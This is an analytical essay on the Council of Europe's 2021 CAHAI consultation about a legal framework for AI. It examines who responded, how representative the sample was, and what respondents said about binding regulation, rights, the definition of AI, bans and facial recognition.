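# The Council of Europe's 2021 consultation on a legal framework for AI

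## How the consultation was run and who answered

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union. In 2021 it had 47 member states, including Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. That spring, its Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) asked institutions what a future legal instrument on AI should contain, and received 260 responses. CAHAI adopted its proposals at the end of the year. Its successor committee then negotiated the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

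### CAHAI and its feasibility study

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, gave CAHAI its mandate on 11 September 2019. CAHAI had until December 2021 to examine, "on the basis of broad multi-stakeholder consultations", whether a legal framework for the development, design and application of AI was feasible and what it might contain. Some outsiders already took part in CAHAI. Besides the 47 member states, the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021) lists 82 observers and participants: six observer states, 24 of the organisation's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and industry associations, and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations.

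CAHAI adopted a feasibility study on 17 December 2020. According to Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument*, a summary by lawyers at Covington & Burling, the study's main conclusion was that existing regulation did not supply the legal certainty, trust and level playing field that AI development needs. The study proposed a new framework of binding and non-binding instruments, with rules that depend on the risk of an AI system in its context. States could add a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, modernise existing treaties on cybercrime or data protection, or write a new treaty, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* explains. By the time of the consultation, CAHAI had already decided that a new framework was needed, but its form and content were still open.

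Three working groups divided the work. The Policy Development Group drafted the feasibility study, then worked on a method for assessing human rights impacts and on guidance for AI in the public sector. The Legal Frameworks Group drafted the elements of a possible binding instrument. The Consultations and Outreach Group (the Outreach Group) prepared the consultation and reviewed its results, which the Legal Frameworks Group was to use as a "non-binding support tool".

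### From forty tools to one questionnaire

The Outreach Group first planned a much larger consultation. By December 2020, it had collected more than 40 possible consultation tools and listed more than 220 stakeholders, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020). Members wanted to consult one type of stakeholder after another throughout 2021, using interviews, meetings and tailored surveys. They also wanted an "AI day" on which citizens in different places would hold discussions at the same time.

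In November, the secretariat told the group that results had to reach CAHAI by June 2021 and that it could not fund even one extra meeting of the group, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020). The group therefore drew up two calendars, one lasting up to twelve months and the other up to four. Even the shorter one kept a general questionnaire for citizens in national languages and online meetings with the highest-priority stakeholders.

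CAHAI's plenary adopted a narrower plan on 26 February 2021. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Multi-Stakeholder Consultation Action Plan* provided for a single "one-size-fits-all" online survey, open only to institutions, with invitations to the stakeholders on the Outreach Group's list. This excluded citizens. It also excluded the list's "globally renowned opinion leaders", among them Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and some thirty others, unless they answered for an institution. Member states could translate the survey or hold national consultations, but did not have to. One delegation disagreed with the wording of question 40, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021). In the published questionnaire, question 40 is the statement that "the use of facial recognition in public spaces should be prohibited".

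The questionnaire had 50 numbered questions. After giving their details, respondents worked through five sections: the definition of AI systems, their opportunities and risks, gaps in existing binding instruments, elements of a legal framework, and policies and measures for development. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) breaks the questions down by type. Twenty-two used a Likert scale, usually with five steps from "I completely disagree" to "I fully agree". Eight were closed questions and eight were multiple choice, often with a cap on selections, such as three areas of risk out of fifteen or five types of application out of eighteen. Eleven were open questions, with a character limit on each answer. Respondents could answer in English or French. The Action Plan put the time needed at 60 to 75 minutes, and the official consultation page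 at no more than 90.

The survey went online on 30 March 2021. It was due to close on 29 April, according to the secretariat's launch email, which Moreira (2021, *CAHAI*) forwarded to a mailing list on internet rights. CAHAI later extended the deadline to 9 May.

Officials repeated at every stage that only institutions could take part, but the online form was less strict. The copy in Global Partners Digital's *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), a British organisation's submission, opens with a choice between answering for an institution and answering "in your personal capacity", followed by a field for the respondent's occupational class. This is why the official analysis contains the odd statistic that 73% of respondents hold a "higher occupation", which describes whoever filled in the form. The published volumes list the responses under organisations'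 names, though a few, such as "İnformation Technologies (Turkey)", are hard to place.

### The 260 respondents

The CAHAI secretariat wrote the analysis report with Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, and finished a draft on 17 June 2021. Respondents chose which of five groups they belonged to. The draft gives each group's share of respondents, from which the number in each group can be calculated.

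| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 30.8% | 80 |
| Government and public administration | 28.1% | 73 |
| Academic and scientific community | 20.4% | 53 |
| Private business sector | 19.2% | 50 |
| Internet technical community | 1.5% | 4 |

The drafters said four responses were enough to represent the internet technical community because it has only six major players, which they did not name.

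Europe accounted for 234 responses, North America for 17, Asia for seven, and South America and Africa for one each. These figures are based on where organisations have their seat, so UNESCO, in Paris, would fall under Europe.

The draft mentions "49 state-based respondents (in Europe and elsewhere)" without defining the term, although 28.1% of the 260 respondents, or about 73, were public bodies. The number appears under the heading "Geographic representation", directly before the breakdown by country and continent, so it most likely means that responses came from 49 countries. In June 2021, however, Andrey Neznamov, co-chair of the Outreach Group, spoke of 49 replies from state-based respondents alongside replies from civil society, academia and the public sector. It is safer not to read the figure as a count of governments.

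CAHAI published every answer in three volumes, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021) and its companions for F to M (2021) and N to Z (2021). The volumes show who responded, and their tables of contents list 261 responses, one more than the official total, and a letter from the European Commission. The secretariat reissued the first volume in July, after the draft analysis, so a late addition may explain the difference.

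Greece has 23 entries, including four municipalities, four regions, the decentralised administration of Crete, the armed forces, the IT directorate of the police, the ports regulator and several ministries and general secretariats. Only three of the 23 are plainly not public bodies. Malta, a country of about half a million people, has 13, including the Attorney General's office and the authorities for gaming, medicines and tourism. Turkey has at least 18, half of them universities, along with two ministries and the Presidency's strategy and budget office. Russia has at least 16: the Ministry of Justice, the government's Analytical Center, several universities and five state-controlled companies (the banks Sberbank and VTB, the nuclear company Rosatom, the defence and technology group Rostec, and Russian Railways). The Turkish and Russian figures are minimums because an organisation's name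 does not always show its country.

Four of the 47 member states account for at least 70 responses, more than a quarter of the total. If the European responses had been spread evenly, each member state would have sent about five. Responses from public bodies are even more concentrated. If the Greek and Maltese bodies all chose the government label, these two countries supplied more than two-fifths of the government group. No German ministry appears in the lists. The French Government and the municipality of Almopia in northern Greece each sent one response, and the two count equally in every percentage.

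Any explanation of these clusters is partly guesswork. Gregor Strojin, CAHAI's chair, credited the turnout to efforts by CAHAI's members, particularly the Outreach Group, to publicise the survey. Greece, Russia and Turkey each had a member in that group. A request passed down through the ministries would explain the Greek and Maltese lists well.

Among large companies, Microsoft, Volkswagen, the French IT firm Atos and Sberbank answered once each, and Huawei answered twice, through Huawei EU and Huawei Technologies SA. Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and IBM do not appear in the tables of contents. CAHAI's Outreach Group had put twelve private-sector companies and associations in its top priority category, including Google, Facebook, Deutsche Telekom and the mobile operators' association GSMA, but of the twelve only Microsoft appears among the respondents. Apple, Facebook, Google and IBM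 were among the 26 partner companies and associations that took part in CAHAI directly. The survey's "private business sector" still contains very little of the industry that was building the most advanced AI systems.

Some respondents had ties to the organisers. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on the Outreach Group's June meeting lists Neznamov as Sberbank's executive director for AI regulation, so he co-chaired the group that prepared the consultation and reviewed its results while his employer was a respondent. Francesca Fanucci, who coordinated the mapping of stakeholders for the Conference of INGOs (the Council of Europe's assembly of international non-governmental organisations), was also a senior legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which answered the survey. Nothing suggests that either organisation's answers received special treatment,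 and each was only one of 260 respondents.

At that June meeting Strojin praised a "very good response rate" and a "very balanced geographic and category distribution". The claim about categories is defensible, since four of the five groups lie between 19% and 31% and none has a majority. But the counts for Greece, Malta, Russia and Turkey contradict the claim about geography. An open survey also has no response rate, because nobody knows how many institutions saw the link without responding.

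### What a self-selected sample can show

The organisers did not draw a random sample. Institutions answered because they had heard about the survey and cared enough to spend an hour or more on it. Those that saw no need for new rules had less reason to answer, especially because the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, the page that led to the questionnaire, presented the need for a legal framework as something the feasibility study had already explained. The 74% in favour of a binding instrument is therefore a share of the institutions that took part, not an estimate of opinion among European institutions at large, let alone the public. A margin of error would have no meaning for such a sample.

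The results are still informative, especially where the majority is large. Each response counts for about 0.4 percentage points, so thirty like-minded answers from one country or network can shift a result by as much as eleven points. A narrow majority may therefore depend on who happened to hear of the survey. A result of 90% is much more reliable, because it leaves at most 26 dissenters. Even if all of them were companies, about half of the 50 business respondents would still have agreed. The open answers are also useful, because an argument or objection can be good regardless of how many people make it.

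Coordination also makes it harder to interpret who answered. ECNL (2021) wrote an answering guide for civil society organisations, especially those that do not normally work on digital rights. The guide recommended options and provided draft text for the open fields, which ECNL said would cut the time needed to 30 to 40 minutes. ECNL also ran workshops. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, offered its members a supporting document whose description on Equinet's website starts with the same sentences as ECNL's guide. ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) links civil society's place as the largest group of respondents to "significant awareness raising efforts" by civil society's own representatives. None of this was improper, and the Council of Europe itself had co-produced a primer with the Alan Turing Institute, the British institute for data science and AI, to help stakeholders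 take part.

The totals allow a rough check of how far respondents copied the guide on two questions where ECNL's advice departed from the common view. ECNL recommended a legal definition of AI that focuses on automated decision-making, and 13.5% of respondents, about 35, chose that option. It also named justice, law enforcement, and customs and border control as the three areas of highest risk, and only 43 respondents ticked customs and border control. About 80 respondents came from civil society, so at most slightly more than half of them could have followed the advice on either question, and probably fewer did, since other groups ticked these options too.

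Respondents did use the guide's reasoning, though. ECNL conceded that its preferred definition was narrow but argued that it would cover the systems with "the most significant human rights impacts today". The draft analysis attributes almost the same argument, including the concession, to the respondents who chose that definition. Where ECNL recommended what most others wanted anyway, as with justice and law enforcement, the totals don't show whether respondents were following the guide or giving their own views.

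Many respondents complained that the consultation offered too few options, or that the open questions left room only for short answers. In response, the analysis says that a limited number of options "forces careful prioritization" and gives the Legal Frameworks Group the most useful information on where there is agreement, debate or deadlock. It calls the consultation a success.

That reply works for the ranking questions, since letting respondents tick all fifteen areas of risk would have told the Legal Frameworks Group little. It does not work where the list lacked an option that people wanted, as in some examples from the draft. Education came third among the areas where AI looked most promising, yet ranked low in the next question, on specific applications. The drafters explained that the only system on the list that they had counted as educational was really a tool of public administration.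 In question 13, on AI systems "proven to violate human rights", respondents could not choose a moratorium, so the drafters had to infer from the answers to a different question what those who had ticked "other" might have supported.

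## Binding law or self-regulation

### Where respondents saw danger and benefit

CAHAI first asked where AI was most likely to harm human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and where it was most likely to help, with up to three choices each. The Council of Europe's draft analysis gives these counts for the main ones:

| Area | Chosen as highest risk | Chosen as most promising |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 140 | 52 |
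| Law enforcement | 132 | 45 |
| National security and counter-terrorism | 63 | 34 |
| Social media and internet intermediaries | 63 | 28 |
| Banking, finance and insurance | 48 | 63 |
| Education | 26 | 72 |
| Healthcare | 24 | 134 |
| Environment and climate | 2 | 86 |

More than half of the 260 respondents chose justice as a high-risk area, and just over half chose law enforcement. The drafters reported these results as 20% and 19%, which are shares of all the boxes ticked, not of respondents.

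Respondents could choose up to five specific systems that concerned them. The scoring of individuals was chosen by 166, facial recognition for law enforcement by 164, and software that analyses employees' emotions to measure their engagement by 129. The drafters described the scoring option as covering "public and private entities", but in the questionnaire it covered only public entities, so the two leading concerns were both about the state. ECNL later reported shares of 92% for scoring and 91% for facial recognition, but the correct shares are 64% and 63%. ECNL seems to have divided by 180, where the scale on the draft's bar chart ends, instead of by the total of 260.

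Respondents worried about AI in courts, police and security services mainly because the state can use force there, people are at their most vulnerable, and AI gives whoever deploys it still more power over them. They also argued that the harm is of a different kind. A court that imprisons someone with the help of a system nobody can explain directly violates that person's right to a fair trial, whereas a wrong diagnosis does not directly violate the patient's right to health, though its consequences may be worse. They added that AI in these areas is more than a tool, because it becomes part of how the state delivers justice and governs.

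The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks. Many respondents had credited diagnostic AI with protecting the right to health, so a system that regularly misdiagnoses one group of patients should count as a threat to that right. In its submission, published in the Council of Europe's first volume of responses, ECNL said the medical benefits depended on datasets with enough information about vulnerable and marginalised groups. But the argument from power holds without the comparison and is enough to explain the ranking.

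Respondents feared court tools that predict reoffending or help judges decide. If neither the defendant nor the judge can see how a system reached its result, the defence can hardly contest it. They had a similar worry about scoring people, because a low score can cut someone off from essential services without an explanation they could challenge. Both kinds of system rely on historical data, so they can repeat past discrimination.

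Civil society organisations used the word "surveillance" almost two hundred times, public bodies just under twenty times and companies barely ten. The drafters took this as evidence that the groups expected very different things from a legal framework. They probably did, but the word count exaggerates the difference, because ECNL used the same sentence about surveillance technologies in its answers to questions 9 and 11, and other organisations may have copied wording from ECNL's answering guide.

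An area could get a low count even if respondents thought it was risky. ECNL did not include welfare among its three high-risk areas, but it warned that AI in welfare systems can shut the most vulnerable people out of social care. Only 32 respondents chose welfare as a high-risk area, but 59 chose software that allocates social services as one of the riskiest systems. When CAHAI asked for risks missing from its list, most suggestions concerned lethal autonomous weapons, although military uses are outside the Council of Europe's remit.

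When asked about AI's benefits, 172 respondents chose faster and more accurate medical diagnosis, and 145 chose the prediction of climate change and natural disasters. The drafters noticed that few explained how these benefits related to human rights. Disaster prediction, for example, is only indirectly connected to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Those who did explain mostly pointed to better access to services such as healthcare and education. Many added that the benefits depended on unbiased data and on regulation.

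The drafters also called justice and law enforcement "the least promising" areas for human rights, but in their own counts justice came fifth of thirteen areas and law enforcement seventh.

### The case for binding law

In questions 14 to 16, CAHAI described three levels of risk and asked how states should treat AI systems at each. In these questions, "impact" means harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and "probability" means how likely that harm is.

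| Scenario | Binding law | Ban | Moratorium | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | 51.9% | 28.8% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Low impact, high probability | 57.7% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 28.5% |
| High impact, low probability | 61.2% | 6.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

In each of the three scenarios, a majority of respondents chose binding law. The share was lowest for the most dangerous systems because about 40% of respondents wanted a ban or a moratorium instead. ECNL, for example, campaigned for binding rules but chose a ban in the first scenario and a moratorium in the third, so only its answer to the second counts under "binding law". Adding bans and moratoria to binding law brings the totals to 92%, 67% and 82%.

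Supporters of binding law argued that those who build and deploy AI have far more power than the people subjected to it. ECNL expected human rights to deteriorate further without "red lines and/or binding regulation and meaningful oversight". Other respondents regretted that several well-known sets of principles, including the OECD's recommendation on AI and the Council of Europe's own ethical charter on AI in the courts, are not binding. Voluntary certification did not reassure them either. Some complained that certifiers are unregulated, which leads auditors into a "race to the bottom" or conflicts of interest, and asked the Council of Europe to set legal requirements for certification.

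In question 20, 85% of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies is sufficient to prevent and mitigate violations, and more than half disagreed completely. In question 19, about 76% disagreed that self-regulation is more efficient than government regulation.

Respondents rated existing law only slightly better. In question 22, 74% disagreed that existing instruments are sufficient, and about 10% agreed. The drafters explained that human rights treaties bind states but do not deal specifically with AI, while AI guidelines are not binding. Respondents named two instruments that come close to being both binding and specific to AI. Many praised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model. They also named Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, whose modernised version also takes algorithmic decisions into account.

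Question 24 asked the roughly 192 respondents who found existing instruments insufficient for their reasons. They could tick as many as they liked:

- 137 said that the instruments provide a basis but fail to protect people effectively against the risks of AI.
- 127 said that they lack specific principles for designing, developing and applying AI.
- 123 said that they give affected people no specific rights, such as transparency or redress.
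- 119 said that they give designers, developers and deployers too little guidance.
- 70 said that there are too many of them and that they are hard to interpret and apply to AI.
- 22 said that they create barriers to AI.

In the open answers to question 25, some respondents asked for a reversed burden of proof, especially in discrimination cases, so that the organisation that develops or deploys a system would have to show that it does not discriminate. Others wanted a legal test of fairness that compares a system's actual results across the groups it affects. Respondents also asked for specific rights for children, a right to refuse AI in certain circumstances without being disadvantaged, and public registers of the systems that public institutions use.

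CAHAI also asked respondents to choose up to five principles, rights and interests that justify regulation. Human dignity was chosen most often, by 182 respondents, followed by privacy and data protection (180), non-discrimination (155), and the possibility of challenging an AI system's decision (135). The drafters ranked transparency fifth, with 114, although their chart shows 116 for freedom of expression, assembly and association. Their conclusions recommend transparency as one of the principles to emphasise but leave out freedom of expression.

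### The case for self-regulation and existing law

Self-regulation had the most support for systems with a low impact and a high probability of harm, where about 74 respondents preferred it. CAHAI did not ask about systems with a low impact and a low probability of harm, which probably include many everyday uses of AI. The drafters called this case unproblematic and expected that self-regulation would have had more support there. They still concluded that respondents supported binding regulation "regardless of the level of risk", which the three scenarios cannot show. ECNL obscured this gap by presenting the 58% in favour of binding law in the second scenario as a result about "low risks with low probability".

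Some respondents argued that technology changes faster than law and wanted companies to help develop the rules so that they could keep up. One suggested as a model the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, through which the telecommunications industry develops mobile network standards. Involving industry in this way is compatible with binding law. Respondents also worried about fragmentation, because a new Council of Europe instrument would have to fit with the GDPR, the EU's medical devices rules and the European Commission's plans for AI. Several warned that conflicting frameworks would weaken trust in European AI products and slow their uptake.

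One can also reasonably argue that existing law covers more than its critics allowed. Respondents' examples of effective instruments included EU directives against discrimination, an EU directive on how police forces handle personal data, the American law on credit reporting and Canada's directive on automated decisions in government. Laws against discrimination still apply when an employer discriminates by using software. For the Council of Europe, the weakness of this argument is that EU law did not bind the 20 member states outside the EU.

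The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) took a mixed position on binding rules. It answered question 24, which was meant for respondents who found existing instruments insufficient, and complained, among other things, that designers, developers and deployers get too little guidance. It opposed a specific liability regime for AI and wanted certification to remain non-binding. But it wanted impact assessments and audits to be part of a binding instrument, which is a substantial concession from an industry association.

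Saratov State Law Academy, a public institution in Russia, fully agreed that self-regulation is both more efficient and sufficient, according to its answers in the Council of Europe's second volume. It chose self-regulation even for systems with a high impact and a high probability of harm.

Not all of the 31 respondents who agreed that self-regulation is more efficient clearly supported it. The A+ Alliance for Inclusive AI, a civil society group based in Switzerland, "fully" agreed that it is more efficient, "completely" disagreed that it is sufficient, and answered "None" when CAHAI asked for the most efficient instrument of self-regulation. It may have misread the statement about efficiency.

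Only 16 respondents agreed that self-regulation is sufficient, and one of them was the Saratov academy. So at most 15 of the roughly 50 businesses that responded agreed, and at least about 35 did not.

As few as 12 of the 35 businesses may have rejected self-regulation by disagreeing with the statement. The other 23 could be the 22 respondents who were indifferent or had no opinion and the one who gave no answer. The drafters wrote that a majority "in the different sectors" considered self-regulation insufficient. That may be true of business, but the totals do not prove it.

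### What the 74% measures

The drafters concluded that a legally binding instrument was necessary and that stakeholders from all sectors, "including government organisations, overwhelmingly support this option (74%)". The 74% figure comes from question 22, which was about whether existing instruments are sufficient. CAHAI did not directly ask whether the Council of Europe should adopt a treaty.

Respondents who found existing instruments insufficient did not necessarily want a treaty. They might have preferred national legislation, an EU regulation, better guidelines or fewer and clearer rules. Two-thirds of the 74% only "rather" disagreed with the statement. The Saratov academy was among them, so the drafters counted one of the firmest supporters of self-regulation as a supporter of a binding instrument. The drafters published no breakdown of question 22 by stakeholder group, so readers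 can check the claim about "all sectors" only by counting the individual responses.

Questions 14 to 16 are better evidence, because respondents had to choose between binding law, self-regulation and stricter measures. About nine in ten wanted binding law, a ban or a moratorium for systems likely to do serious harm. That majority is large enough that most doubts about who chose to answer don't undermine it. But the questions did not specify whose law it should be. The European Commission proposed its own AI regulation on 21 April 2021, while the consultation was open, and some respondents may have had that in mind.

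CAHAI came closest to asking about a treaty in question 18, on the sectors in which "a binding legal instrument" is needed. Because the questionnaire came from the Council of Europe, most respondents would have taken this to mean a Council of Europe instrument. At least 225 respondents named one or more sectors. Respondents chose justice 163 times, law enforcement 158 times and public administration 75 times.

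However, the question had no "none" option, so respondents who doubted that any sector needed such an instrument could only tick "no opinion", write something under "other" or leave the question blank. The Saratov academy named three sectors despite its confidence in self-regulation. The list also left out national security, which had tied for third among the high-risk areas. This may partly explain why public administration received 75 choices here, up from 20 as a high-risk area. The Saratov academy, for example, chose national security in the earlier question and public administration in this one.

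A majority therefore probably supports a binding Council of Europe instrument, at least for courts and police, but its size cannot be reliably estimated. The Outreach Group was more careful than the drafters. According to the Council of Europe's report of its June meeting, the group saw "much support" for binding regulation, "in particular concerning potential high-risk applications", but gave no percentage. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) records that one delegation asked for "a nuanced approach" to the responses when CAHAI's plenary discussed the analysis in July.

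## What the law should contain, and where respondents divided

### Rights and duties with wide support

Respondents agreed on most of the rights and duties that CAHAI suggested for a legal framework. In questions 26 to 42 they rated seventeen statements, and at least 78% agreed with fourteen of them. The Council of Europe's draft analysis gives these numbers, out of 260 respondents:

| Statement | Agreed | Of these, "fully" | Disagreed |
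|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and users must report flaws that could violate rights | 245 (94%) | 202 | 9 |
| A human judge reviews any AI decision in court proceedings | 243 (93%) | 208 | 7 |
| People know when AI makes a decision about them | 241 (93%) | 195 | 15 |
| States strictly regulate AI in elections and other democratic processes | 239 (92%) | 201 | 5 |
| People know when AI plays a part in a decision about them | 230 (88%) | 180 | 20 |
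| People have a right to a meaningful explanation | 228 (88%) | 148 | 21 |
| People can demand that a human review an algorithmic decision | 222 (85%) | 162 | 15 |
| States set up public oversight | 222 (85%) | 170 | 15 |
| AI systems respect environmental standards | 218 (84%) | 154 | 19 |
| People know whenever they interact with AI | 214 (82%) | 146 | 28 |
| Authorities have access to the code for audits | 214 (82%) | 163 | 26 |
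| A human checks facial recognition results that affect someone's freedom | 214 (82%) | 168 | 22 |
| Every organisation has a person responsible for reviewing decisions | 206 (79%) | 145 | 28 |
| Public institutions do not use AI for social scoring | 203 (78%) | 170 | 27 |

Support was lower for broader duties. While 93% wanted people to know about decisions, 82% wanted them to know about every interaction with AI "in any circumstances", which could include a spam filter. In the Council of Europe's second volume of responses, the Fundación de la Inteligencia Artificial Legal, a Spanish foundation, fully agreed with notice of decisions but completely disagreed with notice of every interaction.

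Microsoft, whose answers are in the same volume, fully agreed that a human judge should review AI decisions in court, and "rather" agreed that people should know about AI decisions that affect them. It "rather" disagreed with requiring notice of every interaction with AI, a general right to human review, a responsible person in every organisation and access to code for officials. Those duties would affect much of what a software company sells, while review by a judge would affect little of it.

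Respondents could agree with these statements without saying who would pay for the human reviewers, or whether a court or hospital should give up an accurate system because nobody can explain its results. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how respondents would weigh these principles against other aims.

Respondents had named the scoring of individuals as the most worrying AI system, yet the statement against social scoring had the lowest support in the table. The statement's wording may explain this. It covered any use of AI "to promote or discredit a particular way of life or opinion", which could include a campaign against smoking, and some respondents may have overlooked the word "not" in it. Fundació Actuatech, an innovation foundation in Andorra, listed scoring by public entities among the greatest risks but rather disagreed with the statement.

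CAHAI also asked which mechanisms would best ensure compliance, with up to three choices, and whether each belonged in a binding instrument:

| Mechanism | Chosen among the best three | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | 202 | 79% | 13% |
| Audits and "intersectional audits" | 174 | 69% | 18% |
| Certification and quality labels | 127 | 48% | 33% |
| Continuous automated monitoring | 111 | 48% | 33% |
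| Regulatory sandboxes (tests under a regulator's supervision) | 76 | 40% | 38% |

The drafters wrote that most respondents wanted compliance mechanisms in a binding instrument, but only impact assessments and audits had a majority. Respondents as different as the French Government, Microsoft, the Greek police's IT directorate and the Istanbul Bar Association wanted impact assessments to be binding. The result for audits is harder to interpret. An intersectional audit usually looks for discrimination against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, but France replied that it did not know exactly what the term covered.

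Some respondents doubted the value of certifying systems that keep changing afterwards. They preferred regular reports on a system's effects and a network of independent auditors. 90% of respondents thought it would be useful for the Council of Europe to monitor AI laws in member states, and 89% favoured an observatory for sharing good practice.

The drafters also highlighted a proposal for special courts, or mediation and arbitration centres, to settle disputes about AI. The proposal closely follows the submission from the Istanbul Bar Association, which argued that even the best rules "are bound to remain on paper" unless someone applies them properly.

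### How to define AI

A legal definition decides which systems the rules cover. If it is too narrow, harmful systems escape. If it is too broad, nobody can tell what the law requires. CAHAI asked which kind of definition it should use:

| Kind of definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and technologically neutral | 48.5% | 126 |
| None, with rules based on the effects of AI | 16.5% | 43 |
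| Other | 14.2% | 37 |
| Focused on automated decision-making | 13.5% | 35 |
| Focused on machine learning | 4.6% | 12 |
| No opinion | 2.7% | 7 |

The drafters called the 48.5% who chose this option "the vast majority", although they were less than half of the respondents. The totals support the more modest conclusion that about 65% wanted either a neutral definition or none, while only 18% wanted to tie the law to machine learning or automated decisions.

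Supporters of a neutral definition argued that it would cover many technologies, including future ones, and that laypeople could understand it. Those who wanted no definition argued that any definition would soon make the law obsolete because AI changes so quickly. Supporters of the automated decision-making option, which ECNL recommended, found a broad definition too vague to apply. Many others objected that an AI system does not really make decisions.

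European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, chose "other" and criticised all four options. In its submission, published in the Council of Europe's first volume, it argued that people would find it harder to claim their rights without a definition, and that machine learning is only one method among several. It also argued that a focus on decisions could exclude biometric mass surveillance, which can do harm even when nobody uses it to decide anything.

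EDRi objected to the neutral option because of CAHAI's example, which described AI as sciences and techniques for reproducing human cognitive abilities by machine. EDRi said that this did not cover all the purposes of AI systems. France made a similar criticism, noting that AI is also meant to surpass human abilities, but still chose the neutral option. Respondents who chose it therefore did not always endorse CAHAI's wording.

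In law, a technologically neutral rule is one that does not depend on a particular technology. The A+ Alliance for Inclusive AI rejected the option because "technology is never neutral", an objection about technology itself rather than the scope of the rule. The drafters suggested replacing the word "neutral". The Outreach Group favoured a neutral definition at its June meeting but could not settle whether CAHAI should adopt an existing one, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting.

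### Whether to ban systems that violate rights

In question 13, CAHAI asked what should happen to AI systems "proven to violate human rights" or to undermine democracy or the rule of law. About 142 respondents (55%) chose a ban, 16 opposed one and 89 (34%) chose "other". ECNL later described the 55% as an "overwhelming majority".

Support for some kind of prohibition is probably higher than 55%, because some respondents who chose "other" gave explanations that come close to supporting a ban. According to the drafters, few of those who chose "other" explained their answer. Microsoft wanted to prohibit the particular use that violates rights, since so much depends on context. The Istanbul Bar Association reported that most of its participants favoured a ban, but it feared that developers would continue in secret and asked for strong state monitoring. The Fundación de la Inteligencia Artificial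 Legal questioned the premise, arguing that most systems pose risks but nobody has proved that they violate rights.

The drafters presented a "robust alternative" to a simple ban and attributed it in their conclusions to "a government". That government is almost certainly France, whose submission contains the same steps in nearly the same words:

1. States ban systems whose very purpose violates human rights, such as social scoring.
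2. If a system violates rights indirectly, or in a way that its designers did not foresee, they must correct it. Emergency measures and legal remedies stop the violation in the meantime.
3. If the correction fails, or those responsible refuse to make it, the system goes out of use.
4. States allow exceptions to the ban for certain uses or compelling reasons.

France had ticked "Banned" in question 13 and used the open field of question 50 to explain these steps as what it meant by a ban. It wanted a ban only for systems that by their nature do irreparable and intolerable damage and cannot be corrected. Other respondents who chose a ban may have had similar reservations, so the 55% may have supported quite different policies. The drafters also mentioned increasing penalties, which do not appear in France's text.

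The French approach has the advantage that a hospital, for example, could keep using a useful system if its developer can repair the fault. But the outcome depends largely on how states distinguish a bad purpose from a bad effect. A tool that predicts reoffending has a lawful purpose, so France's approach would normally be to correct it. EDRi considered such tools inherently incompatible with fundamental rights and wanted to ban them outright.

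The exceptions are the weakest part. France did not say which reasons would count as compelling, and elsewhere it asked that European legislation preserve states' powers over national security. The Istanbul Bar Association wanted no exceptions, arguing that even those granted in good faith tend to spread and invite abuse. Many respondents most feared the use of AI by police and security services, so exceptions for these bodies could remove much of the protection.

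### Facial recognition in public spaces

Facial recognition attracted more comments than any other technology. Respondents rated the statement that "the use of facial recognition in public spaces should be prohibited" as follows:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully agree | 91 |
| Rather agree | 46 |
| Indifferent or no opinion | 58 |
| Rather disagree | 41 |
| Completely disagree | 23 |

In total, 137 respondents supported a ban and 64 opposed it.

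Critics' main objections were that facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin, which can lead to wrongful arrests, and that it makes mass surveillance possible. Respondents worried more about surveillance. Better software could reduce the errors, but it would also make surveillance more effective.

EDRi, concerned mainly with surveillance, wanted to prohibit the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of faces and other biometric characteristics in publicly accessible spaces by police, other authorities or companies. When people lose their anonymity in public, EDRi argued, they may stop protesting, journalists find it harder to work, and whistle-blowers can no longer expose corruption safely. Poor and racialised communities, which already face more policing, feel these effects most. EDRi concluded that such surveillance is unnecessary and disproportionate, so human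 rights law cannot justify it.

The IT directorate of the Hellenic Police wanted AI to help investigate "unexpected or suspicious behavior", especially where many people gather, so that police could detect crime and terrorism early. EDRi feared almost exactly this use. The directorate listed facial recognition for law enforcement among both the most promising and the riskiest applications, and acknowledged that people could misuse the technology. It rather disagreed with a ban and rather agreed that a human should check the results. That check might prevent a wrongful arrest, but it would not help someone who avoids a demonstration because the cameras can identify everyone there.

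Microsoft gave the same two answers. It made no argument specifically about facial recognition, but it held generally that developers should assess a system, reduce its risks and test it before use, and that nobody should use a system whose risks they cannot reduce. EDRi could accept that last condition and still demand a ban, because it believed that no safeguard could make mass surveillance acceptable, so the dispute is largely about whether the risk can be reduced enough.

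France also rather disagreed with a ban, but complained that the statement was too imprecise to answer. It said that identifying people live in public spaces can be high-risk, but did not consider it high-risk to search recorded video later during a criminal investigation. EDRi rejected this distinction and wanted to prohibit mass surveillance in both forms. CAHAI's statement covered both, and perhaps also comparing a traveller's face with a passport photo. Some of the 64 opponents and 58 undecided respondents might have supported a ban limited to live identification.

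Respondents' views on the ban did not always match their views on regulation. Saratov State Law Academy fully agreed with the ban, although it preferred self-regulation even for the most dangerous systems. The Greek police directorate opposed the ban but chose binding law at all three levels of risk.

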